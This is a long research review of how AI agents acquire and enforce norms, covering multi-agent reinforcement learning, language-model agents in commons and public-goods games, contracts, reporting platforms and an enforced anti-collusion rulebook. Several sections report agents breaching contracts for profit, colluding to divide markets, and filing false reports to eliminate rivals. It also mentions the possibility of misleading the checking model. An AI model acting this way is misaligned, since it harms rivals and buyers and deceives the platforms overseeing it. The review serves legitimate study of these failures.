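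The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learned what was taboo from a public record, not from a built-in list. The record showed every occasion when one agent had the chance to punish another, and whether it did. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a program that predicted whether the group would disapprove of what the agent saw. In effect, the agents had to build the shared classification that Hadfield and Weingast assign to a court or other public source.

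The agents received a bonus for punishing behaviour that their classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. This gave them a built-in incentive to side with the group, but they were not told which behaviour was good.

In one game, sixteen agents planted red, green and blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as much from green. They would all have done better if everyone planted the same colour, but they disagreed about which, and each preferred eating to planting. In the other game, the agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and cleaning took time they could have spent eating apples.

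Vinitsky and colleagues ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents that used the same learning method without the classifier. On average, groups with the classifier devoted more than half of the field to one colour, and they earned more in both games after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished.

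In some runs the group settled on a bad norm, planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who plant nothing, their classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and the pattern reinforces itself. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

They also used the pollution game to test how much the public record mattered. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with access to the full record. Such a record might be practical for machines with rival owners, since it doesn't reveal their goals or code. Humans could contribute to it too, for instance by honking at a self-driving car.

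Norms that agents learn only from sanctions may be unstable. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, because when learning continued, rewards rose quickly and then fell. They could not establish why, but suggest two possible causes. Agents that had begun to cooperate may still have received stray punishments, which taught the classifiers to label cooperation as wrong. Or the norm may have worked so well that nobody broke it, so the classifiers received no new examples of violations and lost the ability to recognise them. If the second explanation is right, a written rule would help, because it remains in place even when nobody violates it.

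### Learning to offer contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let agents change one another's incentives by agreement. Before play begins, one agent proposes transfers of points that depend on what everyone does. If the others accept, the simulation makes the transfers automatically. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a transfer of 1.5 points from a defector to a cooperator is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

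They prove that if agents can observe everything and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible gives the group the highest possible total reward. The dataset swap, where honesty raises the total from 2 points to 6, shows why. The proposer can offer a contract that enforces honesty and gives the proposer almost 2 of its partner's points. The partner accepts because it still gets slightly more than the 1 point it would get without a contract, and the proposer gets almost 5. Since the proposer keeps nearly all the gain, it does best when the total is as large as possible, but the result can be very unequal.

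The experiments covered five games with groups of two, four or eight agents, from simple dilemmas to simulations of pollution and shared resources. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to agents that see only part of what is happening, and showed that a wider choice of contracts still leads to higher total reward. But it also makes learning harder, because an agent may try a good contract before learning how to act under it, get a poor result and abandon it. Haupt and colleagues developed a training method to reduce this problem.

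In all these games, nobody can break a contract once the others have accepted it. The results therefore show that self-interested agents can learn to use a perfect enforcer, but not how they would fare with an enforcer that makes mistakes or takes bribes.

### What small worlds can show

Simulations make it easier to separate causes. Ellickson had to find places that already had different trespass laws, whereas Köster and colleagues could rerun the same world with one rule added and then test an agent alone. In a summary for DeepMind, Köster and colleagues argue that simulations also avoid a limitation of game theory, which requires the modeller to specify in advance how everyone's choices combine into payoffs. In a simulation, payoffs can arise from simple movements that the agents learn to combine. In one earlier study, agents learned to take turns cleaning a river, as human players had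 done in the same game.

These worlds are tiny, though. The berry world measured 33 squares by 12, and its agents could not speak, so they could not claim to have eaten a berry by mistake, promise to behave better or argue that a rule did not apply to them. A berry was either taboo or not, so the agents never had the good-faith disagreements that courts settle.

The agents also could not interfere with the software that ran the rules, just as people in laboratory games cannot interfere with the experimenter. They had about a billion steps to learn from their mistakes, far more than a market that handled real money could allow.

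### Institutions for minds that can be replaced

Language models can generate arguments about rules, and designers have begun to use them in institutions derived from AMELI. *Institutional AI*, for instance, adapts electronic institutions to language models through a "governance graph" of roles, permitted actions and sanctions.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested whether such rules hold for different agents. They built a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world and refuses impossible ones. They then replaced the settlement's five hand-built agents with a language model. The agents' productivity changed greatly, but the ledger still never accepted an invalid act or credited the same work twice. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and every claim was true,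 so its runs did not test the ledger's check on false claims.

The ledger rejected more attempts in other experiments. When hand-built agents trusted a false report, they wasted about 900 acts per simulated week on tasks that could not succeed. The ledger rejected all 5,455 of these attempts but could not stop the agents from making them.

Marsden and colleagues also changed a rule of evidence without changing the agents. A tribunal had to decide why parts of the mine had collapsed, some of them after saboteurs cut the supports at night. The new rule let the tribunal treat a sudden change in a warning sign as a reason to look more closely. In 107 cases of real sabotage, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75. The tribunal left 28 cases unexplained under either rule, so it had not simply become more cautious. These results come from one simulated world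 in which the ledger always records the physical facts correctly, and none of the agents was trying to get around the rule.

Designers also have to decide which institutions to build. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides these needs into 64 functions and looks for them in OpenClaw, software that individuals and organisations use to run their own agents on the internet. In public documents, Ruan found at most 19% of the functions, mostly technical infrastructure and very little governance. Ruan acknowledges that Parsons assumed societies tend towards integration, while deceptive agents may treat institutions as obstacles. Agents also may not need all 64 functions, since the list comes from a theory of human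 societies.

Gurney and Morstatter (2026) reject that starting point in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*. They argue that familiar institutions suit people, who cannot copy their skills and each remain one person, and that institutions for artificial agents might look quite different. They propose describing any institution by its features, such as who holds which rights and what happens to debts over time, and then searching for untried combinations.

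Their simulation applies three institutions to the copying of an agent's route-planning skill. In the first, the copy becomes an independent supplier with its own account. In the second, the original owner licenses the skill to temporary workers, which have no accounts and disappear after one task. In the third, the copy becomes a successor that inherits its source's commitments but not its money, and related copies share responsibility for each task. Sixteen suppliers, sixteen copies and eight customers completed the same 64 tasks in the same way under each arrangement, with only the ownership, duties and payments differing. Because every task succeeded, the simulation did not test what a customer could recover when a copy failed.

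## Experiments on conventions and peer punishment among language-model agents

Language models train on text that describes human norms, so agents built on them start with knowledge that the berry-eating agents had to learn by trial and error. Researchers have put leaderless groups of these agents into games to see whether they agree on conventions, share a scarce resource and give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders. The agents agree on conventions easily. Studies of punishment have produced conflicting results, partly because they used different models and set-ups.

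### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. The software paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five turns, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group.

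With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or either of two versions of Llama 3, the whole group was using one letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model tested, took longer. Groups of 200 converged in about as many rounds as groups of 24.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose each about half the time on their first turn. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared on the third turn. After failing with both letters, agents that had started with M returned to it 85% of the time, while those that had started with Q returned to it only 45% of the time. M's advantage then grew as agents met others who were using it. A developer who tested only an agent's first choice would have missed this bias, so Ashery and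 colleagues recommend testing groups as well as single agents.

They also added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. In an earlier experiment with people, about a quarter of the group was enough. Among the models, the share ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. The share also depended on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups that started with their weaker letter as the convention abandoned it even when no such agents were added. An outsider who wanted to change a convention in a market might therefore need a single agent or a majority, depending on which model the other agents run on.

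Newer models are no easier to predict. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran versions of 30 classic social experiments on eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna. Each agent played a human participant, with a personality profile taken from a real survey. A larger committed minority won more converts than a smaller one in 38% of runs and fewer in 23%. The minority's size made no difference in the rest.

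### Sharing a lake

Once everyone uses the same letter, no agent gains by using another. Limiting catches in a shared fishery is harder to sustain, because each agent gains by taking more than its share. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what the others had taken and then talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the agents could take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, fishing ended permanently. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, used the same arithmetic.

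The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did, and most of those exhausted the resource in the first month or soon after.

Talking helped the agents avoid overusing the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations, the four most successful models overused it by 22%. Agents mostly used the conversations to agree on limits, with 54% of messages classed as negotiation and 45% as sharing information. Only 1% fell into a category that covered both excuses and punishment. The agents had no way to fine or exclude anyone, so they could only punish each other verbally.

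Many of the failures came from poor foresight. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memories stating how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink, it lasted four months longer on average. But agreements were fragile even among agents that understood the problem. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the better runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

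These models are now obsolete, but recent ones can also empty a shared resource. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, eight agents took 68 or 69 of 80 units in the first round, and more than 80% of runs ended with nothing left. Showing everyone how much each agent had taken did not change the final stock. In a related task, open discussion gave better results than written notes in 80% of runs.

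### Choosing a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* let agents use rewards and punishments, which are stronger tools than talk. It adapted an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which students chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grew by 60% and was split equally among the group's members. Each member of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

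If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, contribute everything and keep their second 20 tokens, each earns 52. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. A lone free-rider among six full contributors earns 67.4, which is 15.4 more than it would earn by contributing. The other six could cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, since the free-rider would then lose 18.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
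|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | nearly 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
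| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the four conventional models. The conventional models settled into high contributions over time. With o1-mini, contributions collapsed and agents left the group that had sanctions. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing around 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting.

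Agents had to give a reason for every decision, and the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the reasons. Appeals to cooperation were 63 percentage points more common in the increasingly cooperative groups than in the collapsing ones. Agents in the collapsing groups more often cited game-theoretic self-interest, the benefits of free-riding or a preference for keeping things simple. In one example, o1-mini argued that the group without sanctions had no way to encourage cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. That reasoning is correct for a single round, though joining that group may have been a mistake.

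The stated reasons may not have caused the choices, and these models differ in more than how long they reason. Among the three o3-mini settings, contributions were higher with more reasoning, although the high setting had only one run. But *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also found that models optimised for reasoning cooperate less. That gap may since have closed, as *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas whether their reasoning is on or off.

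Even the most cooperative models rarely punished. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment did the reverse. Rewards don't reduce the group's total, since each token spent gives another agent a token. But for rewards alone to make contributing worthwhile, each contributor would need to receive about 15.4 tokens a round that a free-rider would not. Rewards also bring back the second-order dilemma, because an agent could keep its own tokens and still receive rewards from the others. By contrast, a believable threat of punishment uses no tokens in rounds when everyone contributes.

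### Punishment that did not help

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) made a more direct comparison with people by copying the game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities. Each agent again had 20 tokens a round and played in a group of four, with and without anonymous punishment. The agents ran on six open-weight Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

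The option to punish raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens among people, but it lowered them among Teo's agents at every size.

| Model size (parameters) | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
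| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Part of the gap between agents and people comes from how they behave without punishment. People's contributions fall steadily when they cannot punish, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The agents' contributions generally stayed flat or rose, so only the largest model had room for a gain of about 12 tokens. This difference cannot explain why contributions went down when agents could punish.

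Poor targeting might explain why contributions fell. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, and its contributions barely fell. Among people, some punishment of cooperators is probably revenge. But Teo found almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing others in the next, and two of the models targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

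The absence of retaliation is weaker evidence than it seems. The sample prompt for the punishment decision lists everyone's contributions in the current round but no earlier punishments, so the agents may not have known they had been punished. Teo's software also recorded zero punishment whenever it could not read an answer.

Other models do retaliate, at least when their prompts encourage it. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) gave GPT-4 agents scores out of seven for boldness and vengefulness and had them play Axelrod's norms game. In one case an honest agent punished a cheat, and a second cheat responded by punishing somebody. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the agents could also evolve metanorms, punishing those who failed to punish cheats. But in two of ten runs with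 very bold and vengeful agents, nearly everyone cheated and the group punished those who tried to stop the cheating.

### Recent models that respond to punishment

Zheng and colleagues got the opposite result from Teo's. Their version of the public goods game had four agents and five rounds, and they ran it five times with each of eight models. Punishment raised final contributions in 36 of the 40 runs and made no difference in the other four. The average gain was about 35 percentage points, equivalent to 7 tokens in Teo's game.

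In one run without punishment, contributions fell from 46% of the agents' tokens in the first round to nothing in the fifth. With punishment, they started at 49%, rose to 56% after some early punishment and stayed there although nobody punished again, so the group still kept almost half its tokens. The lasting effect of early punishment resembles the human pattern, in which the threat alone is enough once people believe it.

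Zheng and colleagues used much newer models than Teo's study did, gave them human personalities and ran fewer rounds. Any of these differences could explain the different result, and nobody has yet run Teo's game unchanged on the newer models. The agents' response to fines may also depend on the personalities. An agent that responds to a fine while playing a 30-year-old survey respondent might not do so when it is buying office supplies for a firm.

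The same models behaved less like people when they had to choose which group to join. In Zheng and colleagues' version of the Gürerk experiment, letting agents choose a group instead of assigning them to one helped in only 45% of runs and hurt in 53%.

Older work also found differences between models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents wrote their own strategies and successful strategies passed to the next generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents used costly punishment sparingly and scored somewhat higher with it than without it, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources. Nearly all of these experiments used groups running a single model, but a market with agents from several providers could contain both kinds of agent.

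### Recall and wording

Any large model has probably been trained on descriptions of Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* open by telling the agent it is in a public goods game, which a model is likely to recognise, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out. An agent could therefore be repeating what the literature says people do when it contributes and punishes, or the textbook solution when it free-rides. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reran the game as a story with Llama 3.3 and o1-mini and found largely the same behaviour, though a model might recognise the game in that form too.

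Zheng and colleagues tested whether knowing an experiment's result is enough to reproduce it. They first asked each model to predict which way the result had gone, then had agents play the experiment. Each score was the share of correct results minus the share of reversed ones. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.85 for predictions and 0.45 for play. Giving the agents the model's own predictions raised the play score only to 0.52, an increase that could have been due to chance.

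So recall doesn't dictate behaviour in general. It could still explain the punishment result, since the models did unusually well on that task.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the institution an experiment is testing. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instruction that set the agents' role, GLM-5.3's score for play ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. Teo kept the payoffs of punishment the same but described it as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions averaged 10.7 tokens under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points". That difference is twice the largest effect of punishment in Teo's main comparison, which used the word "deduction". With the 7-billion-parameter model, calling punishment a fee raised contributions slightly above their level without punishment. No label was consistently best, so a designer can't fix the problem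 by choosing a gentler word.

### What a failure of peer punishment implies

Agents can punish others when instructed to. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents with assigned strategies reliably identified and punished both defectors and members who failed to punish, but setting the penalties was difficult. When the researchers left the size of the penalties to the model, defectors took over by the second round of selection. When the researchers fixed effective penalties, the defectors switched to a strategy that enforces cooperation.

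However, agents rarely seem to choose peer punishment themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let six agents running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed paying to punish one another. They did suggest minimum contributions and a 5% penalty for falling short, but these rules relied on voluntary compliance. An automated search that tested many sets of rules in advance found a harsher set for the public goods game, which required agents to contribute everything and spend a token punishing anyone who didn't. Groups under those rules scored higher on an index combining productivity, survival and harm (0.47, against 0.38 for self-written rules).

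The agents had some reason to avoid punishing, because punishment cost money and the simulation eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds. Their milder rules also adapted better when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that the pot shrank instead of growing, which meant every contribution lost money. The fixed rule still forced agents to contribute and became the worst option. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new payoffs, and they did best.

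In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents designed to imitate people could pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third party. About 65% did so when others could see, compared with 49% in private. Other agents then trusted the punishers with more money, as people do. Most public goods experiments remove this motive for punishing by hiding who punished whom. Teo's agents, for example, could not have earned a reputation as enforcers even if they had punished the right players.

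A group can also uphold norms without fines. The ranchers of Shasta County relied mainly on gossip and favours, and Ashery and colleagues' agents agreed on a letter without any sanctions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, gossip combined with temporary exclusion did better than private reports in 68% of runs and worse in 30%. Letting agents reward contributors helped in 73% of runs and hurt in 25%. Both methods were less reliable than punishment in the same study, but they show that a population that punishes badly may still respond to other pressures.

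Agents also need to agree on what deserves a response. Tewolde suggests that reputation may have worked poorly in CoopEval, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, because the agents saw one another's histories but had no way to agree on how to judge them. Teo's smaller models may have had a similar problem, since they were not told in their prompts that a low contribution was wrong. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need a public rule for the same reason, and neither CoopEval nor Teo's experiment gave its agents one.

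None of the agents in these games acted for a principal. A firm that uses an agent to trade may not want it to spend the firm's money punishing a stranger's agent for cheating somebody else, and the firm can instruct it not to. Peer punishment could then disappear even among models that use it well in the laboratory.

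## Experiments on contracts, mediators and central enforcement among language-model agents

A firm might not let its agent spend money on punishing strangers, but it has less reason to object to contracts, mediators or ways to report cheating, which shift most of the enforcement from the agents to someone else. Language-model agents usually cooperate more when they have these mechanisms, but in nearly every experiment so far, they could not bribe or escape the enforcer.

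### The same games under different mechanisms

Mechanisms are hard to compare when each study uses its own games and models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the games and models the same and changed only the mechanism. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. It told every agent to maximise its own points and had the models play one another in all combinations, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

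The agents played four social dilemmas. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and another was a public goods game for three players. In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest and the other chose whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. Both received the lower price, but if the prices differed, the player who named the lower one also took $2 from the other. If both say $5, each gets $5, but either could get $6 by saying $4 instead, and the same reasoning leads them down to $2.

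Under repetition, the same two agents played each other repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw what their new partner had done recently. A fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done, and what those agents' own partners had done. In the mediator and contract conditions, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted on the proposals. Each agent then decided whether to accept the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract.

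Tewolde and colleagues prove that these mechanisms are about equally powerful in theory. Suppose a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. Contracts and mediators can turn the better outcome into an equilibrium in which every threat is credible. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough. The simpler version of reputation can also make the better outcome an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may rest on threats that players would rather not carry out. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem does not determine what agents will do.

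The experiments found large differences. A score of 0 means that everyone defected, and 1 means that everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediators | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

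Contracts did best partly because a group needs only one good proposal. Agents nearly always accepted the winning contract, and then found it easy to decide what to do. Mediators did worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them, even when delegating was their best choice. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, while under a reputation system the agent must work out what a partner's history means. The agents did this badly. They defected against most partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record gave an agent no advantage. Cooperation under reputation also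 rose when future rounds became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The right-hand column of the table comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more points became more common. With no mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With a mechanism, the models that misused it declined, and cooperation became almost universal. This is encouraging for markets in which firms switch to whichever agent earns most. But the simulation included only six existing models, and their developers had not trained them to exploit these mechanisms.

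Tewolde also cautions that the experiments tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. Contracts might score lower without a vote to select a good one, and reputation might score higher if agents had a shared standard of judgement, which these lacked.

### Contracts that agents can break

In CoopEval, the software transferred points as soon as a signed contract required it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) instead relied on the agents to keep their agreements. An agent representing a caterer and another representing a customer negotiated a supply contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks while prices changed, food spoiled and some deliveries went missing.

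The agents broke their contracts in 16% to 90% of episodes. They did this for extra profit while their partners were complying, even when the contracts were easy to keep. Telling agents not to breach, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less. A principal who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave out such an instruction.

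The agents were also poor at writing contracts when much could go wrong. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. Agents seldom added clauses covering a spoiled shipment or a price rise unless the researchers prompted them. CoopEval could not reveal this weakness, because a contract for a game with two actions can cover every case.

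*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared promises with enforced contracts. Two agents had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One agent started with the red chips and the other with the blue. Reaching the far corner was worth 20 points, and each leftover chip was worth 5. An agent could promise to use its chips for its partner's later moves, but it lost 5 points for each chip it gave up and faced no penalty if it refused.

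Wyse and colleagues then added contracts. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into code, and the game moved the chips automatically. An agent that could not deliver what it owed scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. They found that agents could do better with contracts than with ordinary trading.

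Contracts are most useful on boards where one agent can finish alone and the other cannot. The stronger agent loses 5 points for each chip it gives away, so it has no reason to help unless it gets something in return. If the weaker agent needs one chip, finishing is worth at least 20 points to it, so both agents gain if it gives the stronger agent between 5 and 20 points for the chip. A third type of contract allowed such transfers of points.

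Judging this game was easy because every chip and move was visible. A judge in the catering dispute would have to find out whether the food had spoiled in the kitchen or in the van.

### Reporting rivals to a platform

A platform can rely on agents to report rule-breakers, but some will lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tests this in three simulated settings, each lasting 15 rounds. In the first, agents write social media posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and compete for users' votes. In the third, agents fish a shared lake. The norms come from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries.

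Half the agents in each group were misaligned. The researchers trained some of these on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They instructed others to win at all costs, in some versions with hints or explicit directions to misuse the reporting system.

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke more norms than well-behaved agents and also filed many false reports, although nobody had taught them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. On social media and in the chatbot contest, a platform that removed every reported agent lost good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same misaligned agents mostly reported real offenders. Their honesty in reporting depended on whether it served their interests. A marketer benefits from a rival's removal whether or not the rival has broken a rule, but a fisher gains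 most by stopping whoever is overfishing.

The paper compares five ways for a platform to respond:

- Naive removes any agent that another agent reports.
- Checked has a small language model examine each report and removes the accused only if the report holds up.
- Backfire adds a penalty, removing the accuser if the check rejects its report.
- RepVote gives every agent a reputation for accurate reporting. The platform adds up the reputations behind the reports against an agent, and runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3.
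- EscRepVote works the same way, but each false report damages the accuser's reputation more than the last.

Under EscRepVote, an agent that has filed v valid reports and f false ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3, and one report from it is enough to trigger a check. After one false report its reputation falls to 1/3, and after two to 1/6. It would take four reports from agents with a reputation of 1/6 to trigger a check. Under RepVote, the same two false reports would lower the agent's reputation only to 2/5.

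Reputation also recovers much more slowly under EscRepVote. After two false reports, an agent needs 18 valid ones to return to a score of 2/3, compared with four under RepVote. This matters because a cunning agent could mix true and false reports. If half its reports are false, its reputation settles at about 1/2 under RepVote but keeps falling under EscRepVote, to about 0.07 after ten reports of each kind.

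The scores below measure how well each system removed offenders without removing innocent agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns cover agents made misaligned through training, and the last covers chatbots explicitly instructed to abuse the reporting system.

| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
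| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Backfire had both the best and the worst result among the chatbots. It quickly removed misaligned agents that lied constantly. When they lied less often, it did worse than chance, because it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose valid report the small checking model had wrongly rejected. EscRepVote responds to a false report by giving the agent's later reports less weight instead of removing the agent, so an honest mistake does limited harm. It ranked first or second in 11 of the paper's 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent, which makes it the safer choice for a platform whose operators don't know what kind of agents it will attract.

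Reputation also reduced checking somewhat, since the platform could ignore reports from habitual liars. EscRepVote used less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might attack the checking model directly, for instance by writing posts designed to mislead it, but they did not test this.

### A written ban compared with fines

Agents are unlikely to report an offence that benefits all of them. If two firms quietly divide a market, neither has a reason to complain, so the platform has to find the evidence itself. *Institutional AI* tests a system that looks for such evidence.

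The experiment adapts an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms run by language models sold two products. The firms chose how much of each product to make. Each product's price started at 100 and fell by 0.5 for every unit the two firms together made. In one version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that was cheaper to make was different for each firm.

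If the firms compete in both products, the equilibrium price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 points a round. If each firm makes only the product it can produce more cheaply, it can charge 70 and earn 1,800, about 356 points more, while buyers pay the higher price. The firms in Lin and colleagues' experiment reached such arrangements without exchanging messages.

*Institutional AI* compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained principles that forbade collusion and market division. The third had a public rulebook and a program that enforced it. The program checked each firm's output for signs of violations, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms that went back to competing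 could earn credits to reduce their penalties. The program recorded every step in a log that nobody could alter.

With the numbers above, the smallest fine would take 630 of a firm's 1,800 points, so it would cancel the gain from collusion only if the chance of its being imposed were at least 56%. The next level of fine would take 1,350 points, and a 26% chance would be enough.

| Regime | Average collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
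|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written principles | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rulebook | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The enforced rulebook reduced collusion for all three models tested and for all three pairings of different models. The written principles had little effect overall, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more when given them. Yet in Sajja and colleagues' experiment, a simple instruction greatly reduced breaches. One possible reason for the difference is that skipping a delivery is an obvious breach of a catering contract, while two firms can gradually end up in separate markets through decisions that each look like ordinary business.

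The program had to impose fines, not just threaten them. Across the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it sanctioned at least one firm in 81 runs. When punishment works well among people, the threat is usually enough after the early rounds. These firms kept testing the rules, or never fully understood them.

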